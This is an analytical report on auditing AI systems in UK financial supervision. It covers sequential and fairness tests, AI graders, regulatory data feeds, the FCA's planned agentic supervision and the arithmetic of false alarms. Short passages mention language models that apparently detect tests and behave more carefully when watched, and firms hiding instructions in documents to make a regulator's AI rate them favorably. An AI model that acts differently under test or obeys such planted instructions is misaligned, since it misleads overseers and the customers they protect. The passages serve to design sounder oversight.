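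Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor suspects that the system is right only 40% of the time for one group. Each error multiplies the evidence by 0.60/0.15, or 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. Three errors and one correct answer bring the evidence to about 30, above the alarm level of 20.

A second bet tests whether the system should pass. It starts only after the auditor has used up a search budget (40 cases in the main experiments), because the researchers proved that no valid test could do better than chance before then.

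In their first experiment, the researchers simulated a system that answered 448 science questions and was weak in chemistry. An adaptive auditor, who didn't know the subject of each question, had to learn from the wording which ones to try. It found the weakness more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, who often passed the flawed system. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

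The second experiment used a real tool that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The tool agreed with the experts in 88% of these, but agreement fell below the audit's 83% target in 11 categories. The audit was repeated 40 times, with up to 400 cases each time. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories and detected the problem with fewer cases than every fixed plan except one that used prior knowledge of which categories were weak.

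These small numbers apply to large failures. To show at the same 5% level that bad outcomes have risen from 1% to 2%, a betting test needs about 765 cases, even if the auditor already knows which group to examine. Targeted cases can't be used to estimate the system's average failure rate, because the auditor picked them for being difficult. To estimate how many customers a fault has harmed, a supervisor also needs a random sample, or at least one with known selection probabilities. The tests in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) can use such a sample, even if the probabilities differ between groups and change over time.

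### Fairness audits after an update

Checking whether an update made a model fairer is harder than checking its failure rate, because the auditor must estimate a difference between groups and compare it across two models. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied audits that run the old and updated models on the same new cases. One measure was the gap between two groups' true-positive rates. For a lender, the true-positive rate could be the share of reliable borrowers it approves. Each audit tested whether updating had narrowed or widened the average gap by more than half a percentage point.

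In one setting, they simulated 2,000 audits, each with ten reporting periods of 1,250 cases. They calculated the 95% uncertainty interval in two common ways, called "percentile" and "basic". Both use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate, so the two have the same width.

| Result of 2,000 audits | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
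|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdict | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |

Even with 12,500 cases, the safer method gave no verdict in 96% of audits. The other method reached more correct verdicts from the same data, but about one in ten of its verdicts was wrong, including 13 verdicts that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't. In one audit, the gap had widened by 2.1 points but was estimated to have narrowed by 1.9. A firm that chose its method after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one, so the method and the margin should be settled beforehand.

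Chance adds to the difficulty by making small gaps look larger. Even if a model treats two groups identically, a sample will still show some gap, and an auditor who ignores its direction will always count it as positive. Ceross and Zhu give an example where the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of five points. With 500 relevant cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger in each period, the average estimate of the increase is only about three points. Auditing more periods doesn't remove this error, but taking more cases in each period can reduce it.

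The gap between two groups' error rates can also narrow while one group's rate gets worse. In an example with US census data, updating an employment model narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.5 points. An audit therefore needs to report each group's rate as well as the gap.

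This design depends on the old model still being available, but three of the four models in Facchini's first audit were unavailable within a year. In Ajarra and Basu's *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the firm instead tells the auditor in advance what kind of model it may switch to, and the auditor works out which models of that kind would keep the same gap in approval rates. The auditor needs more labeled cases if the firm has a wider variety of models to choose from. The number also grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so cutting the error from five points to one takes about 25 times as many cases.

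The method was tested on criminal-justice and student-performance data by replacing a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on the criminal-justice data and 0.8 on the student data. The method could help a bank that builds its own credit models, but a firm that rents a language model can't use it because the firm can't describe its supplier's next version well enough.

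An audit also depends on which outputs the auditor can see. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential tests to the available outputs, which may be only yes-or-no decisions. Richer outputs, such as scores, can carry more information, but testing them is only an indirect way to test the decisions. Two groups can have similar average scores but different approval rates if a larger share of one group scores above the cutoff.

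### Who grades the cases

Human grading limits how quickly any of these tests can work. At ten minutes a case, 100 cases a day take about 17 hours, which is work for two or three people. Grading 1,000 a day would take more than twenty. A language model can grade far more, but its mistakes affect the count. If it misses a share *m* of bad cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, it will flag this share of all cases:

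*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose an AI grader misses 10% of bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. When the true rate of bad cases rises from 1% to 2%, the share flagged rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. The CUSUM then needs about 7,300 cases to detect the change, instead of 2,400 with hand grading. AI grading may still be the better choice, since grading 7,300 cases with AI can be faster and cheaper than grading 2,400 by hand.

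The bigger danger is that the grader changes. If an update raises its rate of wrongful flags from 2% to 3% while the lender's model stays the same, the flagged share reaches 3.9%, and the auditor will probably blame the lender. A more lenient grader can also hide a real deterioration in the lender's model. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when one AI system checks another. One workable answer is for people to regrade a random sample of the AI's verdicts, including cases it passed, and repeat this whenever the grader changes. The auditor can then estimate *m* and *f* and correct the count.

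A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge an AI grader, because an average can conceal large differences between categories. Zhou and colleagues found such differences in the clinical-notes tool they audited, which extracts information rather than grading. Its agreement with human experts ranged from 58% to 100% by category and was lowest for identifying high-priority patients, such as those at risk of abuse. An AI grader with a similar pattern could be accurate on routine loan files and unreliable on vulnerable customers.

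### Who picks the cases

Sample-size calculations are invalid if the firm can choose which files the auditor sees. A lender with 2% bad outcomes could remove the files with open complaints and hand over a sample with almost no bad outcomes. If the sample had none, the rule of three would give a misleadingly low upper limit on the rate. The supervisor can prevent much of this by requiring a complete list of the firm's decisions before drawing a random sample from it. It can also check the number of decisions listed against the firm's accounts or payment records. A firm could still leave out conversations that never became applications, so the supervisor has to define what counts as a case.

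Suppliers can also prepare for tests they expect. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. AI tests can mislead even if nobody intends to deceive, because some language models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. A model that behaves more carefully during tests will look safer than it is.

Samples of real use help because the model has already dealt with the customer before anyone selects the case for grading. If every case has the same chance of selection, neither the firm nor the model can behave better only in the sampled cases. But real use rarely provides two customers who differ only in sex or ethnic origin, or enough examples of a rare emergency, so auditors have to construct those cases. Auditors can make constructed cases harder to recognize by copying the wording and format of real applications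 and sending them among ordinary traffic through the channel customers use.

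## Continuous data feeds from firms to supervisors

An audit sample describes only the period it came from. To follow results at many firms between audits, a supervisor needs the firms to keep sending data, which they can do in three ways:

- Scheduled returns: every firm completes the same form by a fixed date, such as a few weeks after each quarter ends.
- Event-driven reports: a firm sends a record whenever something specified happens, such as a complaint or a change of model.
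- Direct access: the supervisor searches data that firms hold themselves or keep in a shared database.

A supervisory data feed is an automated, frequent flow of structured data. The fullest form sends a report each time a firm makes a decision.

Scheduled returns can be slow even when they are monthly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, collects some monthly returns after seven working days and others after as many as 35 working days, according to its *Future banking data* (2026). Counted from the end of the month, these deadlines mean that the PRA learns of a mid-month event between three and a half and nine weeks after it happens.

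### From a firm's logs to an alert

Suppose an AI system refuses an insurance claim on 3 March. The customer appeals, and the insurer reverses the refusal on 20 April. A feed could handle the case like this:

1. The insurer's software records the refusal with a case number and the version of the model.
2. It translates the insurer's own codes into definitions that all firms share.
3. It sends the record to the supervisor that night.
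4. The supervisor's software checks for missing fields, duplicates, impossible dates and sudden drops in the number of records.
5. On 20 April the insurer sends another record with the same case number, and the supervisor's software links the reversal to the refusal.
6. The software compares the share of refusals that insurers reverse with the normal share, for each customer group and model version. It alerts a person if the difference is too large to be likely by chance.

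| Field | Example | What the supervisor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | A code that doesn't identify the customer | Link a later outcome to the decision |
| Decision and date | Claim refused, 3 March | Work out the rate of bad outcomes |
| Outcome and date | Refusal reversed, 20 April | Tell good decisions from bad ones |
| Customer group | Recently bereaved | Find harm that the average hides |
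| Model version | Model name, supplier, host and any fingerprint | See which firms a change has reached |

With a nightly feed, the supervisor learns of the reversal within a day. But the feed does not shorten the outcome lag, which in this case is the seven weeks between the refusal and the reversal.

Agreeing on definitions is harder than sending the data. One insurer may count a refusal as wrong whenever its own staff reverse it, while another may count it only when an ombudsman does. A team from the FCA, the Bank of England and seven banks had this problem with mortgage reporting. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* (January 2020), ten mortgage reports contained 860 definitions of data points. In six weeks the team built a shared model that needed only 160, although nobody had validated it or used it in live reporting.

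Firms can check only some of their data before they send it. In *Transforming Data Collection*, a 2024 response to industry proposals, the Bank of England and FCA agreed to investigate a tool that checks whether a firm's figures are consistent with one another. The Bank rejected advance checks on whether the figures are plausible, because that depends on the economy and the wider market. Similarly, an insurer whose refusals double after a storm can't easily tell from its own figures whether the model has failed or the claims have changed, but a supervisor can compare it with other insurers.

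### What pooling adds

Suppose fifty firms each handle 1,000 cases a month, and an update to a model they share raises bad outcomes from 2.0% to 2.5%. Each firm sees about 25 bad outcomes a month instead of 20. The standard error of the monthly count, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so the increase is 1.1 standard errors. Even at the old 2.0% rate, a firm would see 25 or more bad outcomes in about 15% of months.

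In general, pooling *k* firms of equal size multiplies the strength of a shared signal by √*k*.

| Data | Cases | Normal bad outcomes | After the update | Standard errors above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one month | 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Eight firms, one month | 8,000 | 160 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Fifty firms, five days | 8,333 | 167 | 208 | 3.3 |
| Fifty firms, one month | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 8.0 |

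If the supervisor sets its alarm at three standard errors, it can detect this change with a month of data from eight firms or five days from all fifty. With data from only one firm, it would need about seven months. These figures are for a single check, so a supervisor that checked every day would need a sequential test and somewhat more cases.

The model version field is especially useful when only some firms receive the update. If ten of the fifty do, the pooled count rises to 1,050, an increase of only 1.6 standard errors. But if the supervisor can identify those ten firms by their model version, it sees 250 bad outcomes where it expected 200, an increase of 3.6 standard errors.

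Inconsistent definitions can produce a false signal just as easily. Suppose five of the fifty insurers start counting partly paid claims as wrongful refusals, which raises their recorded rate from 2% to 4%. This adds 100 bad outcomes to the pooled count, an increase of 3.2 standard errors, although no customer is worse off. Firms therefore need to report changes in how they count as well as changes in their models.

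### The Mills Review's proposal

Mills says firms now often work out what a rule requires, assemble evidence, submit it and answer follow-up questions. He wants the FCA to move towards "more continuous, event-driven data and intelligence flows." The FCA could then monitor complaints, pricing and Consumer Duty outcomes across firms in near real time, and send firms fewer one-off requests. AI tools would do much of the analysis, and human supervisors would decide whether to intervene.

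Mills cautions that the data must be accurate, complete, timely, consistent and traceable, to a standard that depends on the decision. A mortgage application, for example, needs verified income data that an auditor can trace, while less precise data may be enough for lower-risk decisions. He also recommends a detailed study of the data layer to establish whether supervisors' AI agents could communicate widely with firms' agents.

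He expects large firms to be ready first, and says smaller ones may need simpler interfaces, more time or a different arrangement. The pooling example offers some support for this, since data from eight firms was enough to reveal the change. But a supervisor that collected data only from large firms could miss a fault in a model that mostly small lenders use.

Mills's last caution is that a supervisor that sees more data will also see more small deviations, and firms may avoid sensible risks if they expect questions about every one. He therefore wants the FCA to consider how large a deviation has to be before it matters.

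Mills argues that continuous data flows would reduce duplicated work, though firms would have to provide better-structured data. Britain has been trying for a decade to make reporting cheaper through automation, but the savings have been hard to achieve.

### Britain's reporting pilots

Work on Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) began with an FCA hackathon in November 2016. At another hackathon a year later, participants turned a small set of reporting instructions into code, which pulled the required data from a simulated firm's systems. The plan was for regulators to publish their reporting rules as code and for firms to label their data in a standard way, so that software could produce the reports. The FCA and the Bank of England tested DRR in two pilots with large banks. The first lasted six months in 2018, and the second ran from February to October 2019, according to the FCA's *Previous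 DRR Phases*.

The second pilot examined whether the system would pay for itself. A large lender spent about £450,000 a year producing mortgage reports and £700,000 adapting to new requirements, excluding technology. The team estimated that automation would cut these costs by a third. But the central body running the system would cost £5.3 million to set up and £3 million a year to operate. After paying its share of the running costs, a large lender would save only 2% a year, and after ten years it would still be £457,000 worse off.

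The case improved under other assumptions. If the central body could reuse existing data standards, a large lender would recover its investment by the third year. If the system covered three kinds of reporting instead of one, the lender would recover it by the seventh year, after being more than £5 million out of pocket. The estimates in the FCA assessment came from a survey of six firms and left out the regulators' own costs. The assessment team thought the idea promising enough to continue, but found no existing product that met all its requirements.

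Neither pilot replaced live reporting. They used prototypes, simulated firms and test files, so they can't show how much sooner data would have reached a supervisor or whether anyone would have acted on it. Austria had gone further by 2020. Its banks and central bank had together built a shared reporting utility.

The successor program, Transforming Data Collection, began in February 2021 with more modest aims. By 2024 the Bank of England and FCA were planning to clarify definitions, build in data checks, give firms a single FCA portal and retire unneeded returns. The FCA was still exploring whether it could publish its rulebook as code. One result of the program is a retail banking return that firms helped design and test. The FCA consulted on it in 2026.

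In 2025 parts of this work moved into a PRA project called Future Banking Data. The Bank of England's *How are we improving data collection?* lists the project's first-year tasks as consulting on deleting underused or duplicate templates, planning further reform, and building a portal that would at first handle authorization applications. The first deletions took effect on 31 December 2025. Retail Banker International reported that the PRA had estimated its proposed deletions would save banks about £26 million a year. But the PRA has no current plans within the project to overhaul the platforms that receive the data. Banks were still answering most of the PRA's one-off requests with emailed spreadsheets more than nine years after the first hackathon.

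### Loan-level data at the Bank of England

Some of the Bank's collections already contain a record for every loan, so staff can regroup the loans themselves instead of asking banks for another table. This can be useful for mortgages, where the Bank, the PRA and the FCA together run more than 50 separate collections because each team designed its own for its own purpose. Many of these collections gather similar information grouped in different ways. The PRA has also found that loan-level collections are clearer for the people who prepare them and produce more consistent reports.

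A record of every AI decision would offer the same flexibility. If a supervisor suspected that a lending model was treating self-employed applicants badly, it could check past decisions at once, provided the feed recorded applicants' employment status.

There is little evidence that such data lead supervisors to act earlier. In 2024 the PRA compared banks' returns and public disclosures, identified banks whose liquid assets looked riskier, and prioritised them for follow-up. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the PRA used returns to find the banks with the largest exposures to the two countries. In both cases the data helped supervisors decide where to look first. But these are the PRA's own examples, and they don't show how quickly it would have acted without the data. Both also relied mainly on ordinary returns.

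In a crisis, the PRA asks for data more often and relies more on the figures that banks' own managers use, because these are available quickly, though it accepts that they may be harder to compare. White made the same point in a speech published by the Bank, and acknowledged that one-off requests can add to firms' costs. A standing feed would avoid this trade-off only for questions its designers had anticipated. The costs are uncertain because the PRA models them using a 2023 survey that few firms answered.

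### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest experiment with frequent, detailed reporting is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order for US shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to build the system in 2012 and approved the plan for it in 2016. The organizations building it declared it complete on 15 July 2024.

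The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) sets out the timetable for each day's trading:

| Deadline, New York time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day later | Exchanges and brokers submit their records |
| Noon, one day later | The operator tells them about errors |
| 8 a.m., two days later | Regulators receive the raw data |
| 8 a.m., three days later | Exchanges and brokers submit corrections |
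| 8 a.m., six days later | Regulators receive corrected data, with each order's records linked |

Regulators therefore wait two days for raw data and six days for more reliable data. Either would be much faster than a monthly return. An AI outcome feed would need a similar process for linking and correcting records, but regulators would also have to wait for the outcomes to occur.

The system has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, and the plan anticipated 14.6 trillion records a year. By 2024 the system was handling 154 trillion events, about ten times as many. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The SEC and the exchanges then relaxed some requirements for linking and storing data, and the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. Poor standardization also adds work, because firms can submit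 data in several formats and the operator has to use computing power to convert them.

Opponents have challenged in court both the SEC's authority to require the system and the way it is funded. An appeals court struck down one funding model in 2025, and under its replacement the operator can't charge brokers after March 2028. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, blames poor governance for the cost overruns and calls for the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget.

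The audit trail gives regulators information they can't get from the older system for requesting trading records, which covers only completed trades. For example, they can use it to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. But the ability to investigate spoofing is weaker evidence of the audit trail's value than a count of cases regulators caught sooner. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether regulators need the audit trail and whether to replace it.

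The EU's Digital Services Act created a feed that is closer to AI monitoring. Online platforms above a certain size must send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission publishes these statements in a database. Each one includes what the platform decided, why, and whether it used automation, but not whether the decision was correct or which version of a model made it. If removals double, the database alone can't show whether users posted more harmful material or an update made the platform's filter too strict.

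### Burden, privacy, gaming and unread data

Firms object most often to the cost. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has put the cost of regulatory reporting at between £1.5 billion and £4 billion a year, across 58,000 firms (A-Team Insight's *UK FCA Targets up to £4 billion of Reporting Costs*). UK Finance and AFME, two financial trade associations, want regulators to delete many requirements and collect only data that helps them make decisions. Some building societies also say regulators question changes in their figures even when the societies have already explained them, according to their trade association, the BSA (2026). A feed that triggered more such questions would add to the burden even if sending the data cost nothing.

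But the number of requirements and their lack of clarity may burden firms more than the frequency of reporting. According to the FCA assessment, the European Commission asked nearly 400 firms to rate causes of their reporting costs from 0 to 4. The number of requirements scored 3.7 and unclear requirements 3.5, while having to report too often scored 2.8. Firms would therefore gain most from a feed that replaced several overlapping returns with one clear set of definitions. At a roundtable in July 2025, firms told the PRA that they strongly supported replacing templates with more detailed data, although they worried about how it would work in practice. The Commission's survey is weak evidence about daily reporting, however, because few of those firms' returns would have been daily.

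Privacy is a more basic objection, because a supervisor can't look for harm to vulnerable customers without data on who is vulnerable. The American audit trail was originally meant to hold names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC removed these requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. The system still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they must ask a broker for the person's name.

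An outcome feed could work in the same way, with firms keeping the names. It would still include sensitive facts, such as a bereavement or an illness, and someone might recognize a customer from an unusual combination of them. Sending only daily totals for each group would protect customers better, but the supervisor could not regroup cases later. British law also limits pooling by restricting how the Bank, the PRA and the FCA share confidential data, even with one another.

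Firms may also learn to improve the figures without improving the results. If a feed counts a loan as bad once a payment is 90 days late, a lender can offer struggling borrowers a payment holiday on day 85. This will help some borrowers but only postpone default for others. The supervisor can make this harder by collecting data on payment holidays as well as defaults. PRA supervisors already look at both arrears and the concessions that lenders make. The supervisor can also draw random cases from the feed and have people check them against the firm's files. As with audit samples, it has to check the number of records against the firm's accounts, in case some were never sent.

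Finally, supervisors may collect more data than they can use. Supervisors of British banks already receive more than a billion rows a month, according to A-Team Insight's *UK Regulators Eye Up Digital Regulatory Reporting*. The PRA has found that some of its templates are used so little that they could be deleted. Better software can search more of the data, but a person still has to decide what to do about an alert. The PRA proposes to link each data collection explicitly to a supervisory or policy task. For an outcome feed, this would mean deciding in advance which alerts each field supports and who must respond to them.

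## AI systems run by regulators

The FCA works with a billion rows of data a day, according to *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech its chief executive gave in June (Rathi, 2026). Staff can't read that much, so a regulator that wants continuous data also needs software to select what they should see. Simple suptech, the technology supervisors use to oversee firms, can send an alert when complaints about a firm double. An AI agent, a system that can use other software and carry out a task in several steps, could also do much of the paperwork of supervision, such as reading board reports and comparing firms' explanations with their figures.

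### From a firm's submission to a supervisor's desk

Suppose the FCA asks 200 lenders how they know that customers understand their loans. An agent could handle the replies like this:

1. It checks that each submission is complete, and puts those most likely to contain a problem at the top of the pile.
2. It tests the evidence against the FCA's expectations. One lender says customers understand its early-repayment charge, and offers as proof that 70% of enquiries turn into loans. That figure measures sales, so the agent marks the claim as unsupported.
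3. It keeps watching the lender's data. Complaints about the charge rise from 12 a month to 30 after the lender starts using a new model version.
4. It drafts a request for loan summaries from before and after the change.
5. It sends the draft to a supervisor, along with the complaint figures and the weak passage from the report. The supervisor can send the request, change it or drop it.
6. It logs the issue and raises it again if the lender doesn't answer.

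A supervisor can confirm in a minute that the lender's report contains the quoted passage, but somebody has to read the lowest-ranked submissions to find out whether the agent placed a worse lender near the bottom in step 1.

### The agentic supervisory model

Mills calls his version of this the agentic supervisory model, and describes the capability in his foreword as a necessity. The FCA would use it throughout a firm's regulated life, from authorization (permission to do business) to enforcement. He sorts the agents' work by the same five levels of autonomy that he applies to firms:

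| Human role | What the agents do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and collaborator (levels 1 and 2) | Search, summarize, draft and check | Stays in full control |
| Consultant (level 3) | Track risk indicators, link evidence across firms, propose further questions | Makes the judgments |
| Approver (level 4) | Prepare requests, findings and supervisory actions; escalate unusual cases | Approves or rejects them |
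| Observer (level 5) | Act continuously within agreed limits | Outside the proposed model |

Mills wants the FCA to build AI for levels 3 and 4, but no higher. An agent could prepare an intervention against a lender, but a person would decide whether to go ahead. He presents the tasks at each level as examples and leaves the full design to the FCA.

A second group of tools would monitor the market as a whole. Besides the pooled outcome monitoring described earlier, Mills suggests tools that search trading data for signs of market abuse and tools that check for risks from many firms depending on the same model, data provider or infrastructure. Others would scan financial promotions for misleading claims and new kinds of fraud.

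The limit at level 4 is less strict than it looks, because Mills also wants the FCA to automate routine, lower-risk processes and makes people responsible for engagement with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication." A supervisory agent might therefore request a missing month of complaints from a firm's agent without human approval. That seems harmless, but a request for 5,000 customer files would be expensive for the firm, so the FCA would have to specify which requests need approval. Mills leaves open whether agents should communicate widely or only where the FCA has considered the particular case.

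The limit also does not cover decisions to do nothing. If an agent ranks 200 submissions and supervisors read the top 20, the agent has in practice decided that the other 180 can wait. Nobody approves that decision, because nobody is given it to review. A wrong decision of this kind could matter more to a harmed customer than a badly drafted letter.

Faster reading would also shorten only part of the exposure window. In the slow Consumer Duty case described earlier, an agent that analyzed every board report on the day it arrived could shorten only the last eight and a half of the twenty months, and the regulator spends some of that time choosing what to examine, questioning firms and agreeing what to publish. The agent would save much more time if it had newer data.

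### What the FCA has decided since July 2026

According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the Mills Review's launch that it expected to move towards the agentic supervisory model. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said that the recommendations built on existing work, including the FCA's own use of AI (International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*). In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes more quickly (Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*).

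Some of the tools predate the Review. The FCA's work program for 2026/27 includes an internal tool that speeds up authorizations and generative AI that reviews documents, with people still making the decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the program also covers sorting the information firms submit.

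The tool the FCA has discussed most is a "first responder" for wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another. In June Rathi said the FCA was exploring agents for this. By 19 October Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, was describing a "market first responder agent" among the tools for supervising transaction reports from about 9,000 smaller firms, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). Three days later, in a draft speech, Rathi suggested that agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and other intelligence, and point out gaps. The draft gave no timetable and left difficult judgments, such as whether an AI had manipulated a market, to human specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

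| Use of AI at the FCA | Public status |
|---|---|
| Speeding up authorizations | Tool included in the 2026/27 program |
| Reviewing documents and sorting firms' information | Included in the 2026/27 program |
| First responder for wholesale markets | "Exploring" in June; described among its supervisory tools in October |
| Reviewing cases and intelligence | Suggested in October, without a timetable |
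| Monitoring Consumer Duty outcomes across firms | Recommended by Mills in July |

The FCA has therefore accepted the direction of Mills's recommendation, but its most developed public plans concern market abuse. Market abuse is an easier place to start because firms already report their transactions, and those reports may show a suspicious pattern of trades. In retail lending, however, a loan that a customer can't afford looks like any other loan on the day the lender makes it. If the first responder succeeded at detecting market abuse, that would be only weak evidence that the FCA could detect harmful changes in retail AI.

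Rusu expects automation to give supervisors more time for complex work. To test that, the FCA would need to measure how long staff spend on each case before and after it introduces the tool, including time spent dealing with the tool's mistakes.

### Why most alarms would be false

Those mistakes could take up a lot of time, because serious faults are rare. The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS. Suppose 1% of them, or 355, have a serious fault. A tool that catches 90% of these faults will flag about 320 of those firms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 35,145 firms, that adds about 1,757 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged firms have a serious fault.

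In general, if a share *π* of firms have a fault, the tool catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of sound firms, the share of flags that are correct is:

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| Change to the example | Share of flagged firms with a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The tool catches every fault | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of sound firms | 48% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of sound firms | 90% |
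| 10% of the firms it checks have a fault | 67% |

Making the tool catch every fault barely improves the figure, because sound firms outnumber faulty ones by 99 to one and produce most of the flags. Reducing wrongful flags helps far more, as does checking a group of firms in which faults are more common (see the last row). Firms whose AI model has just changed might be such a group, which is another reason to record model versions.

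A flag that is right 15% of the time is still useful. To find 320 faulty firms, supervisors would have to examine about 32,000 firms picked at random, but only about 2,077 flagged by the tool. That accuracy is high enough to justify a closer look at a firm, but far too low to justify a penalty or a public warning.

If each flag takes a supervisor two days to investigate, one run of the tool creates about 4,150 days of work, enough to occupy 19 people for a year. Running it every month, with the same number of flags each time, would take more than 220 people. If the errors fell on different firms each time, 46% of sound firms would receive at least one wrongful flag within a year. If the same firms were wrongly flagged each time, staff would learn to recognize the errors, but might then miss a real fault at one of those firms.

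The FCA also expects to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses, in stages from late 2028 to around 2030. PYMNTS argues that staff alone can't cover the extra caseload and that the FCA will need software to rank risks. At the same 5% error rate, the software would produce about 3,000 more false alarms each time it checked those businesses. The estimate of 60,000 may change, and a money-laundering tool would have its own error rates.

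A second tool could recheck the flagged firms. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about 288 faulty firms and 88 sound ones would remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two tools together would catch only 81% of faults. If the second tool instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 879 sound firms would remain flagged and only 25% of the flags would be correct. Two language models trained on similar text could easily make many of the same errors.

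### Blind spots shared with the firms

Shared errors also make the regulator more likely to miss a fault everywhere it occurs. Suppose the regulator's AI misses 10% of faults, and the claims model used by the fifty insurers has a fault. If the AI had a separate 10% chance of missing the fault at each insurer, it would almost certainly catch it at one or more of them. But if the AI misses the fault because it classifies the faulty decision as reasonable, it will probably miss it at all fifty. The chance of missing the fault across the whole market is then about 10%.

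Switching suppliers might not help, because Facchini found that models from different suppliers can share a bias. A better remedy is to detect problems by counting outcomes that don't depend on a language model's opinion, such as missed payments and refusals that ombudsmen reverse. The regulator could then use language models mainly to work out what happened. This approach doesn't work where no such outcome exists or where it arrives too late, and those are the cases where the regulator would be most tempted to rely on a model's judgment.

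Firms may also start tailoring their reports to the regulator's AI. A lender could run its board report through a similar model and revise the wording until the model found no weakness, without changing anything for customers. A dishonest firm could hide instructions in a document telling the model to rate the firm favorably. The regulator can filter documents for hidden text, but polished wording is harder to deal with because the regulator would have to compare the report's claims with the firm's records and have people check some of those records.

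### Monitoring the regulator's model

The regulator's AI can change in all the ways that a bank's can. If the regulator and the bank rent their AI from the same supplier, one update could change both systems in the same week. The bank's AI might stop mentioning early-repayment charges in loan summaries just as the regulator's AI became less likely to flag the omission. The number of flags might then stay flat while customers became worse off.

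Mills says the FCA should ensure that its own use of AI meets the standards it expects of firms, which would include testing after launch. The FCA could do this by replaying old cases whenever the model changes. Suppose it keeps files from 200 firms where investigators confirmed a fault. A tool that catches 90% of them should flag about 180. If an update reduces this to 160, the drop is almost five times the ordinary chance variation. The FCA would also need files from firms without faults to detect a rise in false alarms. An increase in the false alarm rate from 5% to 7% would add about 700 false alarms to each run over 35,500 firms.

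Old cases have two weaknesses. They contain only faults that somebody found, so they can't reveal a kind of fault that everyone has missed. The FCA also publishes many of its enforcement decisions, so a language model may have seen some of the answers in training. Unpublished cases, or invented ones that copy the style of real submissions, would make a fairer test.

Supervisors would have to examine some unflagged firms to look for faults that the tool misses. In the earlier example, about 33,400 firms go unflagged and 36 of them have a fault. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one faulty firm, with roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Examining that many firms would be a lot of work for very little information about the miss rate. The FCA could learn more from the same effort by sampling unflagged firms that had recently changed models or had scored just below the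 threshold, as long as it recorded each firm's chance of being picked.

Someone also has to be responsible for these checks. In October the FCA was recruiting a Head of Agentic AI and Data Science Research, a job that covers both research strategy and model governance, according to EconoTimes. Combining the two means that the person in charge of governance knows the technology well. But the same manager could end up both promoting a tool and deciding whether it is good enough, so the FCA would need testers who report to someone else.

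### Supervisors who defer to the tool

Mills relies on human approval to control the agents. His glossary's standard for "meaningful human control" is demanding, since people must be able to understand, challenge and override the system. A supervisor who has to approve 60 drafts in a morning can reject any of them, but probably won't have time to find out which ones are wrong.

Suppose supervisors who investigate properly clear 90% of the sound firms that the tool flags, while supervisors with ten minutes per case clear 40%. With the same tool, the same rule about human approval and 1,757 false alarms, the first group would leave 176 sound firms under suspicion and the second would leave 1,054.

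The FCA could measure this by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the supervisors reject. It could also compare their decisions with the tool's expected accuracy. If only 15% of flagged firms have a fault but supervisors confirm one at 60% of the flagged firms, they are accepting many false alarms. This comparison works only if the 15% estimate is sound, which is another reason to replay old cases.

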